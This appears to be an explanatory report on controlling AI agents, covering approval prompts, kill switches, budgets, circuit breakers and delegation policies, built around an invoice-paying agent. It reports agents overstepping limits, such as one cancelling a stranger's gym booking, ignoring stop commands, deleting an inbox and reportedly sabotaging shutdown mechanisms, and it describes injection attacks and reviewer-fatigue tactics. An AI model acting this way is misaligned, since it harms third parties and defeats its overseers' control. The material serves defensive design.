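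People caught a larger share of bad requests in the studies where those requests were more common. Bad requests made up half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues and 7 of 18 in Yan's, while each of Anthropic's testers saw only one. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that rarity caused the lower catch rates. Still, the invoice clerk would see bad requests far less often than the people in any of these studies, so it isn't safe to assume the clerk would match any of the higher rates.

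Frequent prompts also lead people to turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. Of the 290 reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved automatic approval, which some users chose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. An invoice clerk should therefore not be able to turn off approval prompts for payments.

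*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) therefore treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. It compares a gate that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500, and argues that the second may be less safe because a malicious action can slip through among hundreds of routine ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. For example, a dishonest supplier could send dozens of genuine invoices for $2,001 before a forged one. The invoice firm could limit how many requests one supplier can generate and treat a sudden increase as a warning.

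The firm can also measure its own catch rate by planting a forged request each week, with the payment function set to refuse it even if the clerk approves it. With 50 planted requests a year and five real attacks, about 1 request in 46 would be bad, which would give the clerk more reason to stay alert.

### The gym booking

An incident in Australia in August 2026 showed how hard it is to decide which actions a user should see. Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, was testing the assistant OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude. According to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*, the agent booked him into a gym class months earlier than the gym allowed. He was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top.

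Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) quotes the agent's reply that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and that it had tested this on the person in first place. The cancellation worked, and Andrew moved up to third. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) notes that Andrew had not explicitly approved the cancellation and that the agent could not reverse it. It advises people to review and approve agents' actions, particularly those that may affect other users or outside services.

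Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* asks how Andrew could have been more responsible, since his request was so ordinary. Nobody would think to tell the agent not to hack anything or remove other customers, which is a good reason to put those restrictions in the runtime instead of relying on the user's wording.

Reading the timetable needed no approval. Booking a class within the gym's normal period arguably needed none either, because Andrew had asked for that, although a fee would have been a reason to check with him. Andrew could not authorize the early booking or the cancellation, because he had no right to waive the gym's booking rules or give up another customer's place. The runtime should block actions like these and show the user the reason, rather than request an approval the user has no authority to give.

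A general assistant's developers are unlikely to have written rules for gyms, but a broader rule could hold any change to an outside service for approval unless the user had specifically requested it. This would have stopped the cancellation, because Andrew had only asked whether a move was possible. Anthropic similarly instructs Claude Code's model-based check to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to act. Calling the cancellation a test should not have exempted it, since the test removed a real person.

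The wording of the prompt would then have mattered a great deal. Andrew might well have approved "Cancel reservation 8812", but given how alarmed he was afterwards, he would probably have refused "Remove another customer from the waiting list, which may be impossible to undo". The gym could also have used a simpler fix by making its own system reject cancellations from anyone but the person who held the place.

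### Should irreversible actions always need approval?

The argument for mandatory approval is that irreversible actions have to be checked before an agent takes them. Fixed rules can do some of this checking, but they cover only what somebody anticipated and what the firm's records contain. A person can notice that an invoice is odd and phone the supplier. If irreversible actions are few, the firm can have someone examine each one properly.

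That last condition is a problem, because many irreversible actions are routine. The invoice agent's 200 daily payments are all hard to reverse, and so are its emails. The AISVS draft sets no minimum amount for the transfers that need approval, so a firm that followed it literally would again face 200 requests a day. Approving small payments in a batch would be a reasonable compromise. Each afternoon, a clerk could approve a list of the 190 smaller payments, with any unusual ones at the top, and examine the 10 larger ones separately. The approval would apply to that exact list. The clerk would probably miss a well-made forgery among the 190, but it could cost the firm no more than $2,000.

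A common objection to human approval is that it doesn't scale. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will deploy agents "by the thousands". If 1,000 agents each made 10 requests a day, and each request took three minutes to review, the reviews would take 500 hours a day, or about 63 full-time reviewers. Most agents shouldn't need the power to do anything serious enough to require approval, and a firm can remove that power from those that don't. If all 1,000 do need it, the reviewers' wages are part of the cost of running the agents.

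Approval also slows agents down. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that frequent approval requests prevent users from starting a large task and walking away. The delay matters less when the runtime can hold one action while the agent continues with others. The invoice agent can process the next invoice while a clerk considers a large one, and few suppliers will notice a delay of half a day. An agent that responds to cyberattacks may have only seconds to act. Its operators could authorise a few reversible steps in advance, such as disconnecting a computer, and still require approval for irreversible ones, such as wiping it.

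Asking users to approve a whole plan also saves time, and users seem willing to reject plans. But a user who approves a plan in the morning cannot account for a malicious email that arrives in the afternoon. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and then of the finished code, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. A payment agent would similarly need a second check on the payment itself.

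The rubber-stamping objection is harder to answer, because those who raise it agree that irreversible actions need a check but deny that people provide one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users must pursue their own goal while judging the agent's accuracy and safety and the likely consequences of its actions. They tire of prompts and tend to accept a system's suggestions even when those are wrong. They are also more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

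Some of these problems have practical remedies. The firm can assign approvals to someone other than the person waiting for the agent to finish. It can also have the clerk work out the amount due from the order and delivery record before seeing the agent's proposed payment. This would take longer, but the clerk has three minutes and only 10 requests.

None of this makes a person reliable enough to be the only safeguard. Nearly a quarter of unsafe requests got through even with the best screen Hossain and colleagues tested. Fixed rules should run first, so that people see only requests the rules would allow. No approval should be able to override a hard limit such as the $20,000 ceiling. Within those limits, there is a good case for requiring approval of irreversible actions whose cost the firm could not easily absorb. If the clerk keeps missing the planted forgeries despite these remedies,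 the firm should stop letting the agent make large payments.

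## Kill switches and automatic limits

Human approval can block individual actions, but sometimes the whole agent has to stop, for example because a fault has made it repeat the same loop hundreds of times or an attacker is steering it. A kill switch lets someone stop the agent from outside the model, while budgets and circuit breakers stop it automatically when it passes a fixed limit.

### Six ways to stop an agent

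People use the word "stop" for at least six operations, and each leaves something undone:

| Operation | What it does | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Stop message | Asks the model to stop | The model carries on |
| Pause | Holds the loop and keeps its state | Parallel branches of the same run may continue |
| Ending the process | Shuts down the program that runs the loop | Sub-agents, queued payments and copied keys still work |
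| Revoking credentials | Makes the bank and other services reject the agent's keys | Payments that the bank has already accepted go through |
| Quarantine | Cuts the agent off from the network and other agents but preserves its files and memory | Jobs it has already handed to other systems continue |
| Rollback | Restores records to an earlier state | Money and emails that have left the firm stay gone |

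A full kill switch must at least end the process and revoke the credentials. Quarantine is useful when staff want to find out what went wrong, because ending the process may destroy the evidence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Sentry, a hardware design from Nvidia that monitors agents from outside the computer they run on. Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its boundary, but this is the vendor's figure, and few small firms will own the equipment.

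### Asking the model to stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, had OpenClaw sort through her email. She had told it to ask before acting, but it deleted hundreds of messages, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* reports that she scrambled to stop the agent and that she called the episode a "rookie mistake". TechCrunch's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, adds that the agent ignored repeated stop commands from her phone, so she had to run to the computer where it was working.

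Yue had first tested the agent on a small inbox, where it did well. She suspects that the larger inbox triggered compaction, where the runtime summarises a long context to make room for more. A summary can leave out an instruction, so a safety rule that exists only in the context may disappear halfway through a task. A button on her phone that ended the process would have stopped the agent even if she is wrong about the cause.

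*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured how often models obey a stop message. Agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini checked the health of a server and received an order to halt after their first or second command. No agent stopped in any of the 40 runs, and they ran about 2.5 more commands on average. All 20 agents that received the order as a message in the conversation acknowledged it but still finished the job, while those that received it in the output of a command never mentioned it. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time on the same setup.

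These models are old, and current ones may obey halt orders more often. But Munirathinam also added a small program to the harness that ended the loop as soon as the halt order appeared. It stopped all 120 runs across six models, while asking the agents to stop worked 23% of the time on the same task. The program works by no longer querying the model, so it would work the same way with next year's models. In some tests, models have even sabotaged the mechanism that was supposed to shut them down.

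An agent can also obey the wrong person. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. If a kill switch works through conversation, anyone who can join the conversation can use it. The invoice firm's switch should require a member of staff to log in, and the agent should have no access to the switch's code or settings.

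### When "cancelled" does not mean stopped

Many developers use the cancel function in their agent framework, the ready-made software on which they build the loop. This function is outside the model, but it may still fail to stop the agent's actions. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the controls of six widely used open-source frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Most of the tests used small programs with no language model, so any failure in those tests had to come from the framework.

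All six frameworks failed in some way. Some actions took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled or timed out. Five of the six can pause for approval before an action, but in all five, the pause held only the branch awaiting approval, and an action on a parallel branch went ahead. At the invoice firm, a payment could still go through after a clerk had pressed "cancel" and seen that the run had ended.

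It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary use. When Khan ran real models in unmodified frameworks, an action went through during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the problem did not arise unless an injected instruction caused it. Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, so some users have encountered them, but the number is unknown.

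Khan's fix is a separate gate that checks every action and refuses any from a cancelled run. It blocked every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change. Like any execution gate, it fails if an action can bypass it. The invoice firm could get most of the benefit by making its payment function check, just before it contacts the bank, that the run is still active.

### What the switch must reach

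Ending the agent's process may leave a good deal running. A complete stop has to reach five things, in this order:

1. The process that runs the agent's loop, so that the model makes no new tool calls.
2. Its sub-agents, which may run as separate programs. The invoice agent's sub-agent has no tools, so it could do little harm alone, but other sub-agents may hold keys of their own.
3. Queued jobs. The invoice agent schedules payments, and the bank will make tomorrow's transfers even if the agent no longer exists.
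4. Credentials, because an attacker who has copied a key can use it without the agent.
5. New launches. If the arrival of an email starts the agent, the next invoice will start it again.

When money is leaving the account quickly, the firm should first turn on a setting in the payment function that refuses every payment from an agent. The setting takes effect at once, and staff can then work through the five steps in this list with less pressure.

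Staff can easily get the fourth step wrong, because replacing a key may not cancel the old one immediately. Cisco's *Rotate and Revoke Secrets for the Agent Principal* explains that in one of the company's products, the old secret remains valid for 30 days after a rotation unless an administrator makes it expire sooner. An attacker who has the old secret could keep using it until it expires.

The fifth step matters because operators often configure software to restart after a failure, and a restart program can't distinguish a deliberate stop from a crash. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, Nvidia's OpenShell runtime addresses part of this problem. It issues new credentials whenever an isolated environment restarts, which invalidates the old ones. If an operator deletes the environment, the frozen agent inside it cannot resume.

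### The Berkeley profile and its Stanford critic

A profile from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity extends NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to agents. It recommends automatic shutdown when an agent crosses a risk threshold, a manual shutdown method as a last resort, and safeguards that prevent an agent from getting around either one. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* reports that the profile calls for emergency shutdown at levels 4 and 5, the top two on its autonomy scale. Autonomy is a questionable threshold for requiring emergency shutdown in agents that make payments, because even a closely supervised agent can send payments too fast for anyone to stop.

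*Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a March 2026 article from Stanford Law School, criticizes the profile for treating shutdown as if it stopped a single entity. An agent may already have delegated tasks, distributed keys and started parallel work, and "killing the parent does not recall the children". The article proposes adding a way to isolate the agent and reverse its changes after a stop, controls on messages between agents, and limits on frequency and spending that take effect before anyone needs the switch.

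The criticism about an agent's children is right, and the second, third and fourth steps above address it in practice. A firm can take those steps only if it knows which children exist, so the runtime should record every sub-agent, job and key as the agent creates it. Revoking a key could also revoke every permission derived from it, depending on how the firm records delegation.

Other parts of the critique go too far. Every tool call is a discrete step that a runtime can hold for a checkpoint, although the article argues that agents don't work in such steps. Its proposed remedy is its author's own catalogue of 48 controls, but one of these, a limit on spending and frequency, is close to the threshold triggers the profile already recommends.

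### The cost of eleven minutes

The automatic triggers deserve more attention than the manual switch because people react slowly. Suppose a fault in the order database marks hundreds of settled orders as open. Several copies of the invoice agent, running in parallel, start to pay them a second time, making 30 payments of $2,000 each per minute. The weekly limit of $6,000 per supplier doesn't prevent this if the payments are spread across enough suppliers.

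loss before the stop = payments per minute × amount of each × minutes until the stop takes effect

If it takes 11 minutes to notice the fault and stop the agent, the agent makes 330 payments and $660,000 is lost. Eleven minutes would be a good response time, because someone has to notice the payments, decide that they are wrong, find a person with the authority to stop them and reach the switch. The switch may also be slow to take effect. AWS describes revoking an agent's identity as a way to cut off access "within minutes", and each minute costs another $60,000. Even credentials that expire after ten minutes would give the agent time to spend $600,000.

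Now suppose the payment function allows at most 40 payments an hour. The agent reaches the limit after 80 seconds, and the loss stays at $80,000. A person would have to notice the fault and stop the agent within 80 seconds to achieve the same result.

The 40-payment limit should apply to the previous 60 minutes. If the count restarts on the hour, an agent that malfunctions at 9:55 can make 40 payments before 10:00 and another 40 just after, doubling the loss to $160,000.

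### Budgets and circuit breakers

The hourly limit is a budget, a cap on how much of something an agent can use in a given period. Firms can also set budgets for money, running time, model tokens, repeated steps or the number of sub-agents. When an agent uses up its budget, the runtime blocks further requests until the period ends.

A circuit breaker goes further by blocking payments until somebody resets it, which matters when nobody is watching. With the rolling hourly budget alone, the agent can make another 40 payments each hour, so a fault that lasts for nearly three hours costs $240,000. If the 41st request trips a circuit breaker, the loss stays at $80,000 all night.

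At 200 invoices in an eight-hour day, the agent averages 25 payments an hour, so a limit of 40 leaves room for busy periods. A limit of 30 would reduce the maximum loss to $60,000 but would trip more often on genuine work. False trips do little harm here, since few suppliers will notice a payment that arrives an hour late. The bigger risk is that staff may learn to reset the breaker without looking, as people do with approval prompts. The reset screen should therefore show which payments tripped the breaker.

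An hourly limit on the number of payments misses slow faults. An agent that made 35 wrong payments an hour, each of $2,000, would stay under the limit and could lose $560,000 in an eight-hour working day. If the agent normally spends about $80,000 a day, in payments averaging $400, a daily budget of $120,000 would stop it after 60 of the $2,000 payments. The firm needs both limits, because a fault can produce too many payments or payments that are too large.

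DZone, a website for programmers, describes a breaker that checks for other signs of trouble before and after each tool call. Some conditions always halt the agent, while weaker signals add to a score that first pauses it and then stops it. The article advises against making a second model the final judge, so that staff can reproduce each decision. The invoice firm should start with the fixed conditions, because a score may stop the wrong runs until somebody has tuned it on real data.

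It also matters where the count is kept. Microsoft says that most tools for controlling agents' costs sit at a gateway and count requests for each key. One run may use several keys, start sub-agents and hand work to another service, so each key can stay within its budget while the run as a whole goes far over. Microsoft's solution is to attach one identifier to everything in the run and charge it all to one budget. Payments are easier to count because they all go through the same payment function. If the firm counts them there, ten copies of the agent still share the limit of 40.

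### How AISVS ranks automatic limits

The AISVS draft chapter, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, spreads these mechanisms over all three levels:

| Level | Budgets and breakers | Wider shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Budgets for each run, covering time, tokens, money, nested calls and parallel work; a tool that exceeds its own quota stops | None |
| 2 | Running totals across a chain of requests; breakers that end the run when it exceeds a budget | None |
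| 3 | Tests of runaway loops and partial failures | Rate limits for a whole group of agents; shutdown of all or selected agents within a set time, with no new ones starting; rapid revocation of an agent's credentials |

The draft also states that a single token cap at a gateway does not meet the budget requirements, for much the same reason Microsoft gives.

The first level is roughly a budget that refuses requests, and the second is a breaker that ends the run. For the invoice agent, an unattended night would cost $240,000 with only the budget and $80,000 with a breaker. A breaker takes little more work to build than the budget, so it seems reasonable to require both of any agent that can spend money.

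Rapid credential revocation looks misplaced at level 3. Even a small firm can lose money to a copied key, and blocking a key at the bank is not an advanced technique. The released standard may have moved it to a different level.

### A stop in the middle of a payment

A kill switch that stops an agent too abruptly can cause the kind of error it was meant to prevent. Suppose a clerk presses the switch after the payment function has sent a transfer to the bank but before it has marked the invoice as paid. The firm's records still show the invoice as unpaid, so the agent pays it again when it restarts.

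The remedy is for the payment function to give each payment a unique number and record it before contacting the bank. After a stop, staff or software can use these numbers to check with the bank on every payment that has no recorded result. The agent shouldn't do this itself, because it may be faulty and its memory of the run may be incomplete. Resuming an interrupted run is also risky. In both versions of LangGraph that Khan tested, an action that came before a pause could run again when the run resumed.

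Khan defines an action as done once the tool can no longer reverse it on its own. The kill switch should therefore block every payment that has not reached that point and let the payment function finish recording those that have. This takes only a moment, and the function must not start anything new in the meantime.

Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control*, an open specification, pairs the kill switch with handoff and compensation. Handoff passes an unfinished step to another agent, and compensation offsets an action already taken, such as by cancelling a reservation. Compensation may not work for a completed bank transfer, because the firm can usually only ask the recipient to send the money back. Handoff also needs care, because the next agent may receive the same malicious email that made the first one dangerous. The AISVS draft requires tested compensating actions at level 3,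 which seems right because they are so specific to each task.

### When a sudden halt does harm

Stopping the invoice agent for an afternoon harms almost nobody. But if someone stops an agent that adjusts the refrigeration in a vaccine warehouse while the compressors are off, the stock may spoil within hours. An operator who knows this will hesitate to press the kill switch, which is dangerous if the agent is at fault.

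The usual way to prepare for a shutdown is to have something ready to take over. In June 2026, the Reserve Bank of India published draft guidance that would require financial institutions to be able to override, suspend or deactivate AI models, including through kill switches. According to *An AI Kill Switch Is Only Half the Control*, an article by the security vendor Indusface, the draft would also require continuity plans for when a model fails or is unavailable, with fallbacks such as manual work or a backup system. The consultation closed in July.

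In the warehouse, the switch would transfer control of the compressors from the agent to an ordinary thermostat set to a safe temperature. The agent's process could then end without harm. The fallback should be simple and should not share the agent's likely faults. A second agent with the same model and sensors may make the same mistake. Staff also have to test the handover so that they find problems, such as an unplugged thermostat, before an emergency.

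Automatic breakers need the same treatment. Ending the process when the agent exceeds its token budget would be harmless for invoices but could ruin the vaccines. A general requirement should therefore be that the agent loses its power to act and the system enters a safe state that its operators defined in advance. For the invoice firm, this means that the agent makes no payments and staff pay urgent bills through the bank's website. The firm needs that fallback if the stop lasts for weeks, because unpaid suppliers may stop delivering.

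### Legal duties to provide a stop

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, the person overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

The duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because European standards bodies had missed their deadlines. By October, the bodies had published only the quality management standard for high-risk systems, so firms have no official European standard that defines an adequate stop button. Raposo (2026),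 in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has mostly given itself more time. The invoice agent is probably not high-risk, so the duty probably won't apply to it even after these dates.

The main US proposal on kill switches is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. It is still a bill, so nobody has to comply with it. The text drafted for introduction would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to write rules within 90 days of enactment. Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

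The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if developing the system took more than $100 million of computing power. After a serious incident, the Secretary could order a company to take measures up to a full shutdown. Serious incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

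The Secretary would have to weigh the risk a halt poses to critical infrastructure and consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version.

The invoice firm would not be a covered company, since it offers no AI system to others, but its model's provider might be. An order to the provider could stop the firm's agent without warning, because the provider would have to notify operators only "to the extent practicable". The order would not affect anything outside the provider's systems. Payments already scheduled at the bank would still go out, so the firm would need its own kill switch even if its provider had a perfect one.

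*The Law of Stop* argues that if engineers cannot build a reliable stop into an agent, no law can create one by declaring that it exists. Khan's results suggest that, in practice, a company could point an inspector to a cancel button that reports success while the action goes ahead.

### What to require

For any agent that can spend money, delete data or contact outsiders, a firm should have a switch outside the model that blocks new actions, ends the process, revokes the agent's credentials and prevents a restart. Automatic limits catch only the faults their designers anticipated, so someone must also be able to stop the agent manually. For example, an automatic limit on payments won't stop an agent from emailing confidential prices to the wrong people.

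Budgets and a simple breaker should have the same rank for agents that spend money. In the runaway case, they prevent $580,000 of the loss before anyone notices a problem. Like the payment cap, they are easy to specify, test and build, but an attacker can still stay below the limit.

The requirement for the switch should specify a result and a time limit. For example, no new payment may leave the firm more than one minute after a clerk presses the switch, including payments from queued jobs, sub-agents and restarted copies. A firm can check this twice a year with a test account, and should include a run that stops halfway through a payment. The cancel buttons that failed in Khan's tests would meet a requirement that only called for "a kill switch".

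A tested fallback should be mandatory only where a halt could do serious harm. Quarantine that preserves evidence and budgets that follow a run across several services should be recommended rather than required, because their value depends on how complicated the system is. Automatic compensation and the shutdown of whole groups are harder to build and test, and a firm can wait to add them until it runs more agents than a person could stop one by one.

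## Policy languages for delegation

A firm can withdraw all of an agent's authority only if it has a record of the authority the agent has passed to its sub-agents. A policy language for delegation expresses that record in a form that software can enforce.

### Delegation and impersonation

The quickest way to give the invoice agent access to the bank is impersonation, which means letting it log in as the accounts manager. The agent can then do anything she can do there, the bank records the agent's payments under her name, and she can't cut the agent off without changing her own password.

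In delegation, the agent acts under its own identity with limited authority. The records show that the invoice agent paid on the manager's behalf, and she can withdraw its access without losing her own. The two-permission rule described earlier depends on delegation.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise developers to build each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own cryptographic keys, and to refuse access to any agent or key not listed in a trusted registry. But *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a design for an agent operating system, reports that most frameworks identify an agent only by a self-declared name or an API key (a password for software). The agent's own code can read the key, so anyone who takes over the agent can also use its identity.

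### What a grant contains

A grant records who delegates authority, who receives it, which actions it covers, when it ends and whether the recipient can pass it on. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) lists the details to specify for the actions: the tools, the resources, the permitted range of each parameter, the time window and whether a person has to approve.

*SentinelAgent* (2026) formally defines a chain of delegation. Each grant has an identifier, a giver, a recipient, permitted actions, a stated purpose, policy constraints, an expiry time and a signature. It also contains a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the grant it derives from. In a valid chain, the first giver is a human user, the recipient of each grant is the giver of the next, and every hash matches the earlier grant. An auditor can therefore trace any payment back to a person.

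The stated purpose is the hardest of these fields to enforce. Software can compare an amount with a limit exactly, but it can only estimate whether a payment fits a purpose described in words.

### The narrowing rule

Let S(parent) be the set of actions an agent can take, and S(child) the set its sub-agent can take. The narrowing rule is:

S(child) ⊆ S(parent)

A sub-agent must not be allowed to do anything its parent can't. If every delegation in a chain follows this rule, no agent in the chain can do anything the first agent can't. Zou and colleagues apply the same rule to time, so a sub-agent's authority can't outlast its parent's. They also limit the depth of the chain, and revoking one agent's authority also revokes the authority of every agent below it.

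The rule covers individual actions but not totals. Suppose the invoice agent can pay a supplier up to $6,000 a week and gives two sub-agents the same limit. Neither sub-agent can pay more than its parent, but together they can pay $12,000 a week. As with the hourly limit, the payment function has to keep one shared total.

A sub-agent can also do harm through its parent. The attachment reader can't make payments, but if it returns the wrong amount, the invoice agent may pay that amount.

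### A policy for the invoice agent and its reader

Here is a short policy in an invented, readable notation. It leaves out the agent's lookups and replies. If more than one rule matches a request, the first one applies.

```
GRANT A: from the accounts manager to the invoice agent
 1  Expires after 90 days.
 2  May pass on the right to read one attachment, and nothing else.
 3  ALLOW reading email and attachments in the invoice mailbox.
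 4  ALLOW a payment if the order is open, the amount is $2,000 or
    less, and the supplier's weekly total stays within $6,000.
 5  HOLD a payment for a clerk if the order is open and the amount
    is over $2,000 but no more than $20,000.
 6  FORBID changes to any existing grant.
 7  DENY everything else.
```

GRANT B: from the invoice agent to the attachment reader, under A
 8  Expires after ten minutes.
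 9  May pass on nothing.
10  ALLOW reading the attachment to invoice 4471.
11  DENY everything else.
```

Now suppose the software receives three requests. The invoice agent first asks to pay $1,450 to a supplier that has already received $3,000 this week. It then asks to pay $2,600 to another supplier. The orders for both payments are open. Finally, an attacker manipulates the invoice agent into writing a new Grant C, which lets the reader pay up to $500, and the reader asks to pay $400.

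| Line | Agent pays $1,450 | Agent pays $2,600 | Reader pays $400 under Grant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In date | In date | In date |
| 2 | Does not apply | Does not apply | Grant C is invalid, because the agent can pass on only the right to read |
| 3 | No match | No match | Does not apply to the reader |
| 4 | Match, with a weekly total of $4,450 | No match, amount too high | Does not apply to the reader |
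| 5 | No match | Match | Does not apply to the reader |
| 6 | No match | No match | No match, since Grant C is new |
| 7 | Not needed | Not needed | Does not apply to the reader |
| 8–9 | Do not apply | Do not apply | Grant B is in date, and the reader passes nothing on |
| 10 | Does not apply | Does not apply | No match |
| 11 | Does not apply | Does not apply | Match |
| Result | Allow | Hold for a clerk | Deny |

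The narrowing rule alone would have permitted Grant C, because $500 is well within the invoice agent's own limit, but line 2 blocks it. *AGENTCAP* (2026) includes a similar control, which requires an explicit rule, with a maximum depth, for each kind of agent that delegates and each kind that receives.

The drawback of line 3 is that the invoice agent must hold the right to open attachments in order to pass it on, although the firm would prefer that the agent never opened one. The manager could avoid this by issuing Grant B herself.

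### General languages and languages made for agents

The firm could write most of this policy in a general language such as Cedar, which Amazon developed, or Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent (OPA). Both can also express rules for people and ordinary software, so the firm may already have staff who know one.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing policy languages don't suit agents, whose access needs change during a task. This matters little for the invoice agent, which does the same job all day. Fernandez suggests using OPA as one component of a system that also tracks delegation and past actions, because OPA evaluates each request in isolation. For the same reason, line 4 of the invoice policy works only if the payment function supplies the supplier's weekly total with each request.

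AgentSpec is a language for agents in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example from *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. The rule is easy to read, but somebody still has to write the code that decides who counts as family. Luo and colleagues criticise AgentSpec for requiring a lot of such code. Their system lets users set policies through visual forms, although they don't report testing whether the forms lead to better policies.

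In tests by Wang and colleagues, AgentSpec rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe code from running. A rule can also prompt the model to examine its own plan, but this only influences the model and may not prevent the action. A payment rule should therefore hold or stop the action instead.

Progent's rules allow or forbid calls to a tool according to the call's parameters. Software checks the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. The policy can also change during a task:

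1. A language model reads the user's request and drafts the first policy.
2. After a tool returns new information, the model may propose an updated policy.
3. A solver, a program that reasons about logical conditions, checks whether the update would allow any call that the current policy blocks.
4. If it would not, the update takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval.

If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a change from P to P′ can take the automatic route only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). This is the narrowing rule applied to one agent over time.

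In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email, which include posting a summary to the messaging service Slack. Adding the Slack tool widens the policy, so it needs approval. Restricting messages to the user's own account narrows the policy and takes effect immediately. If another email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the model may propose adding the email tool, but the solver detects that this would widen the policy, and the approver can refuse it.

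AgentSpec and Progent restrict which actions an agent can take, but their rules don't record who authorized those actions. A firm that uses either for delegation would need to record that separately.

### How well Progent works

The 2026 revision of the Progent paper reports tests in which GPT-4o, now an old model, acted as the agent and also wrote its policies. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Alhindi used, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as good at their ordinary tasks, but they show those scores only in charts. A simpler defence that removed whole tools blocked more useful work and stopped fewer attacks, because it could not allow a payment to one person while forbidding the same payment to another.

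These results are weaker evidence for the narrowing check than they appear. In the main tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The check therefore blocked nothing, and the protection came from the policies that GPT-4o wrote. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone, written before the agent read any outside content, reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. Rejecting every expansion was more secure than approving every one.

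No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion of it. But the researchers assumed that this person was alert to security and would, for example, never allow payments to unrestricted recipients. The people in the approval studies were often much less careful.

The Progent paper also tests attacks that tell the model to loosen its policy. These raised the attack success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval. Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that use only what the task requires, and the paper excludes two such AgentDojo attacks, which steer the agent towards a different but genuine hotel.

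Only 6% of the updates needed approval. If the invoice agent's policy changed once per invoice, that rate would add 12 approval requests a day to the 10 large payments that a clerk already reviews. The agent's job allows a fixed policy, so the firm can avoid those requests.

Progent also stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded against a team of seven agents. A single policy covered the whole team, so the result doesn't show how well it would limit what one agent can pass to another.

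### Grants that enforce narrowing with signatures

Cryptography can build the narrowing rule into the grant. In one common design, the manager signs Grant A with her private key. To pass authority to the reader, the invoice agent adds a block of further restrictions and signs the result. The payment function verifies every signature and applies every restriction in the chain. The reader can't remove the manager's restrictions, because changing a signed block invalidates its signature.

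*Vouchsafe* (2026) describes two existing token formats for delegation. Macaroons let holders add restrictions one after another, but a service may need a shared secret or an online check to verify the token. Biscuit tokens use public-key signatures, which a service can verify offline, and express their restrictions in a small logic language.

With signed grants, nobody has to write the narrowing rule into a policy. In *AGENTCAP*, a request for wider authority is malformed, so the software rejects it. *InterSAGE* (2026) checks each narrowing by comparing two sets and verifying a signature, without interpreting a policy at each step.

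Offline verification makes it harder to stop an agent quickly, because an offline service cannot learn that the manager revoked a grant a minute ago. *AGENTCAP* therefore checks every grant in the chain for revocation each time, without reusing earlier results. Payments justify the delay this adds, but a short expiry time may be enough for a low-risk task such as reading a public document.

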